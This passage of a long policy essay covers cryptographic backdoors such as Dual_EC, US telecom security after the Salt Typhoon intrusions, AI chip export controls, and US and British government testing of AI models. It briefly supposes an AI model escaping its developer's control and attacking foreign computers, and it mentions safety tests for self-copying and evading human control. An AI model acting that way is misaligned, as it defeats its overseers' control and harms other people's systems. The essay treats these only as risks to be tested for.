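| Logjam, early 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |

Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so a browser could be vulnerable even if its programmers had followed the standard exactly. About 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two large prime numbers. After a week of computing on each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

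There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack widely, and engineers' mistakes, as well as the export rules, made the attacks possible. But Adrian and colleagues point out that the weak keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. After two decades of faster computers and better mathematics, many others could break them too. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol.

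This is path dependence, although it wasn't self-reinforcing like Pólya's urn, because nobody gained much from keeping one more vulnerable server. The weak methods survived mostly through neglect. Once people knew about the danger, the share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK fell by more than four-fifths in a week, and Adrian found only 1.8 percent still vulnerable a year later. Popular sites responded more slowly. The damage was evidently easy to repair, but nobody showed that it needed repair for 15 years.

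### A standard with a hidden weakness

Someone who wants to read encrypted messages can also interfere with how computers choose keys. Keys have to be random, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers used to generate them doesn't need to try trillions of keys.

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for civilian agencies, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had promoted it. The generator relied on two fixed values, and whoever chose them could also keep a secret third value that let them predict the generator's output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked for Microsoft, explained this danger in 2007. They didn't show that the NSA had kept such a value, and the standard stayed in force.

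In September 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks described a $250 million-a-year NSA programme that sought to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and influence standards. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) states that the reports gave Dual_EC, a random-number generator, as an example. NIST withdrew Dual_EC in 2014. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to drop its support sooner "regrettable".

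Someone else later exploited the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers later found that intruders had replaced one of the fixed values, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders included hackers linked to the Chinese government, so a design America meant to use for spying on others may have helped China spy on Americans.

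The NSA's two jobs conflicted, as the Atomic Energy Commission's had, and intercepted messages were easier to count than prevented thefts. In 2013 a presidential review group proposed making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency. The government rejected the idea, and in 2016 the NSA merged the two branches. The merger was reasonable in one respect, because people who break codes are good at finding weaknesses. The NSA now does some of the government's AI testing for similar reasons. But outsiders can use that expertise safely only if they trust the agency to report what it finds.

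### The seeds

Dual_EC also made people suspicious of standards that were probably sound. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which websites and phones use to agree on keys and verify signatures. Each curve came from a starting number, or *seed*, that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Critics wondered whether the agency had searched for seeds that produced curves with a weakness only it knew about.

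Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee associated with the seeds, had told people that they came from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and amateurs spent years guessing them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure and reproducing the seeds.

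The discovery makes a trick very unlikely. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a rare class of weak curves by choosing among about 2^70 possible seeds. Even if the NSA could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable results, it had only about 2^30 choices, or roughly a billion. Its chance of finding a curve that takes 2^70 attempts to find would have been around one in a trillion. Valsorda still can't explain why the NSA passed over about half the valid seeds, but the calculation already allows for that.

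In the 1970s the NSA helped revise the 56-bit national standard without fully explaining the changes, and many people feared a hidden weakness. Their suspicion of the design appears to have been misplaced. Around 1990 academic researchers rediscovered a method of attack and found that the design resisted it unusually well. But the critics were right to worry about the key, which had shrunk from 128 bits in IBM's earlier cipher to 56 after discussions with the NSA.

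Most specialists already trusted the elliptic curves before October, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation reduced confidence in good encryption. The NSA could have prevented much of this in 2000 by publishing a few lines of code and the times it had used. By the time Anthropic found the answer, engineers were preparing to replace the curves with methods that can withstand quantum computers.

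## Telephone networks: equipment bans and security duties after Chinese intrusions

In 1994, while the Clipper chip was failing, Congress secured the government's access to telephone calls another way, through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law made telephone companies build their networks so that police with legal authority could listen in. Thirty years later, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into several of those networks and copied some information from the wiretap systems. As with Juniper's firewalls, China benefited from something America had built for its own eavesdropping.

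The United States has tried to keep China out of its telephone networks in two ways. It has banned Chinese equipment and companies, and for ten months in 2025 it also held that American phone and internet carriers had a legal duty to secure their own systems. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was responsible for most of both approaches. Because both involve the same rival, industry and regulator, comparing them is a better test than the earlier cases of whether rivalry favours measures that hurt the rival over measures that burden companies at home.

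### Paying to remove Huawei and ZTE

American officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment, to spy through their equipment or switch it off. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, partly under government pressure, but many small rural carriers had bought its equipment because it was cheap.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which Trump signed in March 2020, passed with almost no opposition. It required the FCC to keep a list of equipment that threatened national security, now called the Covered List, and to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Each carrier had a year from its first reimbursement to finish the work, according to an FCC notice.

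Congress appropriated about $1.9 billion, which covered only 39.5 percent of the costs that the FCC had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. Carriers had to cover the rest themselves. The FCC announced the shortfall in 2022, but Congress did not act until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion more. The FCC repaid the loan after a sale of radio frequencies in June 2026. The two sums come to just under $5 billion, or an average of about $40 million for each of the programme's 126 projects.

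Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that carriers had finished 13 of the projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026. Most had faced a deadline of 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to most of those that missed it. In its report to Congress, the FCC blamed the initial shortage of money, supply delays, a lack of workers and bad weather. The programme has lasted through two changes of president and eventually got its money, but most of the projects were still unfinished more than six years after nearly everyone in Congress agreed that the equipment was dangerous.

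### From Chinese companies to foreign products

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List can't get it. The list used to name particular companies. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes how the FCC then started to add whole categories of foreign-made products: drones in December 2025, home routers in March 2026, and power inverters and mobile robots in July. (Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid.)

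The new categories apply to every foreign country. A device generally counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 percent of its cost. The ban therefore covers a new router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Taiwan, unless the company gets an exemption. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls this "security-driven industrial policy" and notes that courts will find it hard to undo. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) likewise describes a move away from targeting specific high-risk suppliers. This looks like partial conversion, because a list meant to keep out companies that Beijing could control is now also used to bring manufacturing home.

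The router rule may even work against security. Models that the FCC had already authorized can stay on sale, but new models need fresh authorization, so a manufacturer might find it easier to keep selling an old design than to replace it with a safer one. On 26 June 2026, the FCC closed a similar gap for companies named on the list by barring imports of their older models too, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

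American companies have won some exceptions. Within two weeks of listing foreign drones, the FCC exempted models that the Pentagon had cleared, and it later exempted toys. In August the Pentagon narrowed the inverter category to exclude products that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit. The remaining costs are still large. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies that opposes the expansion, estimates that the year's additions could cost $5.3 billion over five years. That is slightly more than the cost of the whole Huawei and ZTE programme, and unlike in that programme, buyers are not being reimbursed.

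The exclusion of Chinese carriers was also less complete than it looked. The FCC had refused or revoked licences for three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. In August 2026 a bipartisan House investigation's report, *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), found that the FCC could limit what they sold but could not remove their equipment or their connections to other networks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks they had kept appeared in routes to servers used by the hackers who had broken into American carriers. In November the FCC voted to bar the three companies from obtaining American phone numbers and to restrict providers that use Huawei or ZTE equipment (KNRS, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*, 2026).

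### How Salt Typhoon got in

In autumn 2024 American officials revealed that those hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into major carriers. The officials eventually counted at least nine, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers had been inside some of them for years. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* explains that they obtained records of whom people had called, when, for how long and from where. In some cases they also intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

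Banning Huawei would not have stopped the hackers, because they exploited flaws in American products. In August 2025 American and allied agencies listed known flaws that the hackers had used around the world, in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco had published a fix for one of these flaws in 2018. Biden administration officials thought that basic precautions, such as installing fixes promptly and requiring network administrators to log in with more than a password, would have made the campaign much harder and costlier for China.

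*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the federal cybersecurity agency, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's networks. The agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. That seems optimistic. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness from the report, in an old protocol for connecting calls between networks, only for scouting and not to break in. Congress also still hadn't imposed standards two years after the intrusions became public, when the case for them was much stronger.

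### Ten months of a legal duty

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, the FCC's Democratic majority ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks. The relevant section requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" (where it routes calls) happens only with lawful authorization. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore keep out anyone without that authorization. A carrier would probably break the law if, for example, it left default passwords unchanged or ignored known flaws.

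The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write security plans and certify them every year. It never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the public comment period never began.

Three associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February. In November the FCC did so and dropped the proposed rules as well, by two votes to one. FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) sets out the majority's legal argument, which has three main parts:

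- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted after public comment, and it had adopted none for this duty.
- The section covers switching premises, but the ruling extended it to every part of a carrier's business.
- "Interception" means catching a communication as it travels, and the ruling also covered stored information.

The second point is fairly persuasive, since the January ruling barely addressed the words about switching premises. Accepting the third would leave a large gap in the law, because much of what Salt Typhoon took appears to have been stored records.

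The majority also called the ruling vague because it applied the same duty to giant and tiny carriers and didn't tell them which weaknesses to fix first. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to install fixes faster, restrict access to their systems and share more information, "where practical and commensurate with the risk". In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the three associations welcomed the agility the reversal would give them.

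Gomez replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that "collaboration is not a substitute for obligation". The FCC had set no milestones, so nobody could tell whether the voluntary approach was working. She had proposed that both parties write clearer rules together, with public comment, but the majority had refused. Legal doubts might justify withdrawing the January ruling, but they don't explain that refusal, because the majority itself wrote that public rulemaking was the proper way to implement CALEA.

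There is also little evidence that cooperation works better. Carriers were cooperating voluntarily with the government before Salt Typhoon, and the majority acknowledged that the hackers had used "avoidable weaknesses", some of which were still being exploited. Flexibility has some value, because attackers change their methods faster than regulators change rules, and a carrier could satisfy a checklist while missing a new danger. But changing default passwords is good advice for companies of any size and is unlikely to go out of date.

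### A lost inquiry and a law that keeps expiring

The National Transportation Safety Board's independent investigations help airlines learn from crashes. President Biden's administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board to do something similar for serious computer intrusions. The cyber board could not compel testimony, but in 2024 it bluntly concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to American officials' email accounts.

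The board was investigating Salt Typhoon when, on 20 January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop wasting resources. The inquiry ended without a report. The department was probably not trying to protect the carriers, since the dismissals covered every committee. But concern about China did not prevent them from ending an investigation of one of the worst Chinese intrusions in American history.

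A third domestic measure, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, has much more support from business. It protects companies from certain lawsuits, including claims that competitors are colluding, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. The protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only in short-term spending bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). They have lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026) and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts.

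Hardly anyone opposes the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035, and in November banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress for the same extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible. He will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the cybersecurity agency that has the same initials.

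Companies have mostly continued to share information anyway. Michael Daniel, who leads an information-sharing alliance of companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. In this case the sharing has outlasted the legal instrument, at least for a year, presumably because companies that share warnings also receive them.

### Who pays, and what keeps a measure alive

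| Measure | Who pays | Who gains most | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment | Huawei and ZTE; the public; small carriers during the shortfall | Competing equipment makers; people whose calls China might have monitored | 53 of 126 projects complete in June |
| Covered List | Foreign manufacturers; American importers and buyers | American manufacturers | Expanding, with exemptions |
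| Carriers' duty to secure networks | Carriers | Customers and officials whose data China might steal | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Companies whose mistakes it might expose | Companies and agencies that could learn from them | Members dismissed in January 2025; no Salt Typhoon report |
| Threat-information law | Few; people whose data companies share without need | Companies that share warnings | Due to expire on 11 December |

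The prediction mostly holds. The same FCC withdrew the carriers' security duty and expanded the equipment bans, and it justified both decisions partly by the threat from China. The rivalry argument for the duty was about as strong as such arguments get, since Chinese hackers had targeted the man who became president. The duty's withdrawal is therefore hard to reconcile with the S + r(a − c) illustration, in which a measure that helps the country compete should gain support as rivalry grows. The illustration leaves out how well organized the burdened companies are, and the carriers have three trade associations while Huawei has no voters in America.

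But bans are also hard to carry out when Americans have to pay for them. Congress underfunded the removal programme for more than two years, and the FCC exempted products that mattered to American companies. The FCC does sometimes impose security duties on domestic firms. In 2025 it required companies that operate undersea cables to write and follow security plans. Those companies need an FCC licence, and the FCC's legal authority over them was clearer, so doubts about authority probably contributed to its different treatment of carriers.

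Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025) reports that commissioners voted along party lines. The change of party explains when the duty ended, but not why the duty was partisan when the bans weren't. Trump signed the equipment restrictions into law, Biden's FCC tightened them, and Trump's second FCC tightened them again. The bans also rest on an act of Congress, whereas two commissioners could withdraw the ruling that imposed the duty.

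Industry lobbying is a plausible explanation too, although the associations may not have needed to persuade Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman that month and had dissented from the January ruling before they filed their petition. Lobbying can't explain the difficulties of the threat-information law, which business wants and one senator, Rand Paul, has blocked. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so the law's prospects may improve without any change in relations with China.

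Congress is now considering a weaker measure for carriers than the duty they escaped. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary security practices and an optional certificate from an outside assessor. Warner had criticized the FCC's reversal, and according to The Record, he and other Democrats had warned that voluntary codes without penalties would not stop Chinese hacking. He may have decided that this bill was the most Congress would pass. A certificate could give insurers and large customers something to insist on, as the nuclear industry's grades did. But unlike reactor owners, who have to help pay for each other's accidents, carriers have no such stake in each other's break-ins.

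## AI chips: export controls and bargaining with China, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department was trying to keep American AI chips out of China while the FCC was removing Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. Competition with China was the main argument for the controls from the start. In January 2025 officials added conditions meant to protect advanced AI models from theft. They have since loosened the controls and tightened them again, saying both times that they were protecting America's lead.

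### Why chips are worth controlling

Developers train the most advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips that run together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because they come from a few factories and have to be shipped.

Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 calculations would take about two months on 50,000 H200s (10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds) and more than ten years on 760.

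In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. Officials feared that China would use AI for weapons and surveillance. The rule may prevent harm by keeping chips from a hostile army, but it did nothing to make any AI system more reliable or harder to steal.

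The rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on one of its chips and kept selling it in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed connection speed from the definition in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but has enough fast memory to run trained models very well. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly in an industry like this. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites press reports that updates were expected at least once a year.

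### Security in exchange for chips

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them, and everyone else faced licences and limits. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H200s a year could go to most countries without a licence.

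The diffusion rule had more safety content than any other American chip control. It restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Nobody could send these weights to China. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that in most other countries, only companies from the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Companies that wanted blanket approval to build large data centres abroad would also have had to meet security standards. The government was using foreign demand for American chips to get better protection against theft.

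The protection was incomplete because export rules don't govern how a Californian company guards model weights in California, and the diffusion rule didn't require anyone to check whether a model was dangerous. Still, a model stolen from a badly guarded data centre abroad can be used to do as much damage as one stolen in the United States.

The rule's security conditions never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced it would not enforce it. The baseline security duties for approved data centres would have begun only in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments had protested the rule. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where American companies were announcing large chip sales.

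BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The diffusion rule therefore stayed in the regulations in name only for 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November.

This outcome fits poorly with the S + r(a − c) illustration, in which guarding weights survives with or without rivalry because it helps with both safety and competition. The most likely explanation is that the Biden administration had attached the storage standards to a tiered worldwide licensing system that many companies and governments disliked. The Trump administration abandoned both, although it could have kept the standards and dropped the tiers.

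### Two ways to beat China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. Huang argued that it was better for America if China depended on American chips than if it had none, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that resuming sales endangered America's military and economic edge in AI.

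| | Deny China chips | Keep China dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Chinese developers will fall behind without American chips | Chinese companies will build their own chips if they can't buy American ones |
| Main supporters | Security officials; many members of Congress | Nvidia; Lutnick; White House AI adviser David Sacks |
| Who stands to gain | American AI developers; Chinese chipmakers, which lose a competitor | Nvidia; Chinese AI developers |
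| What would count against it | Chinese chips catch up quickly | China refuses to buy, or buys while building its own |

The two sides mainly disagree about how soon Chinese factories could match American designs. A ban could hold China back for a long time if catching up would take ten years, but if it would take two, the ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in return for a short delay.

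In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly as good as leading American ones. Phenomenal World argues that the controls therefore failed, because DeepSeek either didn't need restricted chips or got them anyway. But the controls could have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it. The case for making China dependent on American chips also weakened that summer, since the strategy only works if China buys them. Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the H20 and later banned purchases of Nvidia chips more broadly.

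In the S + r(a − c) illustration, a chip ban has a positive a under one of these theories and a negative a under the other. Suppose S = 1 and c = 1. Someone who believes in denial might set a at 3, so their support rises from 3 to 5 as rivalry grows from r = 1 to r = 2. Someone who believes in dependence might set a at −2, so their support falls from −2 to −5. Greater rivalry strengthens both views without bringing the two people closer to agreement. A safety condition attached to the ban then depends on which of them is advising the president.

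In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China. The deal gave the government a financial reason to keep approving sales, a form of policy feedback, but did nothing to make the use of the chips safer.

### What H200 buyers had to promise

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by deciding on such exports case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. It justified the change much as the government had justified keeping such chips out of China. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and describes the rule's main direct benefit as better national security.

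The new rule did come with conditions, and several of them look like safety measures:

- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must have physical security and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- China can receive at most half as many of each product as American customers do.
- The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.

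The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The screening is meant to keep out prohibited users, such as companies linked to the Chinese military. These precautions are reasonable if the concern is China's power, but none of them covers how a buyer stores model weights or whether its models are dangerous. The administration was able to attach conditions to chip sales, and it used them mainly to protect America's lead and chip supply.

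The rule also treated Chinese companies differently depending on where they would use the chips. A Chinese company could now apply to use H200s in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but BIS would still presume denial if the same company wanted to use them in its own data centre in Malaysia. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres owned by others.

### Closing the rental loophole

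BIS finally addressed rented chips on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 H200s in one data centre or a linked group. With that many chips, the training run described earlier would take more than ten years. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because BIS considers smuggling more likely there, although American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

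Nvidia had lost some of its influence by then. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. News reports accused the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling. The department's inaction after May 2025 had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

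The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Rivalry with China had been just as good a reason to close the loophole a year earlier, so the scandal and the struggle between departments probably explain the timing better than the rivalry does.

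The rule's stated aims include preventing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. But it also abolished the diffusion rule's control on model weights, and with it the security standards for storing them abroad. This removed the regulations' main protection against theft, even though the limits on China's access to computing came back in a stricter form. The government can apparently still restrict a particular model, as it did in 2026 when it used export controls to take an Anthropic model off the market temporarily.

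### Asking a chip where it is

Smugglers can sell a chip to a buyer in Malaysia and then move it to China, so some members of Congress want chips to help verify their location. A chip could answer a coded signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds (5 each way) can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a computer there, and smugglers could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

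The Chip Security Act would require some way of verifying a chip's location, though not necessarily this method. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

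The House committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. A department that wanted to please chip companies could satisfy the law with the weakest method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman is surely right about this. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the deadlines are too long, since the department would have up to a year to impose the first requirement.

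The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but location checks could later have wider safety uses. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous training runs, each would want to know where the other kept its large groups of chips. The 1963 test ban lasted partly because each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. However, China is unlikely to welcome a tracking device that Congress designed to enforce sanctions against it. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden controls in the H20. Their suspicion resembles foreign customers' distrust of the Clipper chip.

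*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act. House and Senate leaders had already approved the plan. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) had predicted that the Megaspeed affair would help such measures.

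On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own expanded programmes for complying with export controls, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). The company had by then reinstated Huang, who was about to testify to Congress. Voluntary checks may catch some smugglers, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in persuading Congress that a law is unnecessary.

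### Controls as something to trade

A ban in a defence act would at least be harder for a president to trade away than a Commerce Department rule. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to firms they owned at least half of, to stop them from evading controls through subsidiaries. On 9 October China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, which American manufacturers need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their measures as part of a trade truce, with BIS suspending its rule for a year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

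New restrictions can also be part of the bargaining. BIS announced the November 2026 rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing before such meetings. If China had offered enough in return, the government could have delayed or weakened the rule. The TikTok case suggests that even an act of Congress gives limited protection, because a president negotiating with China can decline to enforce it.

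China has used controls on AI technology as leverage too. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's algorithm abroad, which gave the Chinese government a say in any deal.

Export lists are generally better at keeping valuable technology in a country than at preventing its misuse. The diffusion rule exempted published weights, which made practical sense because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But a criminal can misuse a published model as easily as a secret one, and can often use a restricted model through a website or an app.

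### Guardrails on the same table as tariffs

Negotiation between rivals can also produce safety measures that neither could adopt alone. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from both governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

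If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick warning through the channel might help China stop the attack and keep it from assuming the American government was responsible. Bessent wanted either side to be able to send such warnings promptly. But two months after the agreement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

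In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into how to define it. The agreement is vaguer than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

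Rivalry had not prevented any of this, and fear of what the other side's AI might do probably helped bring it about. But at the same summit, Trump and Xi discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm products and a trade truce due to expire in January. A quarrel over any of these could interrupt the AI talks. The incident channel would be safer if technical staff on both sides ran it separately from trade negotiations, because a warning about a runaway model would be most valuable when the two governments were barely speaking.

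## Government testing of advanced AI models in the United States and Britain

A government can warn a rival about a runaway model only if somebody has noticed that the model is dangerous. Companies test their own models, but they also want to sell them, so since 2023 the American and British governments have tested some of the most powerful ones themselves. These tests are the closest real equivalent to the imaginary weapons test. American testing began with a legal duty to report, which lasted less than 15 months, and now runs under rules that the public isn't allowed to read.

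### A reporting duty under a Korean War law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they were protecting the weights and how the model had done in safety tests. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, copy itself, or evade human control. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 1,000 times lower.

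A developer could easily tell whether it had crossed the threshold, because it knew how many chips it had used and for how long. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained specifically to hack could be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

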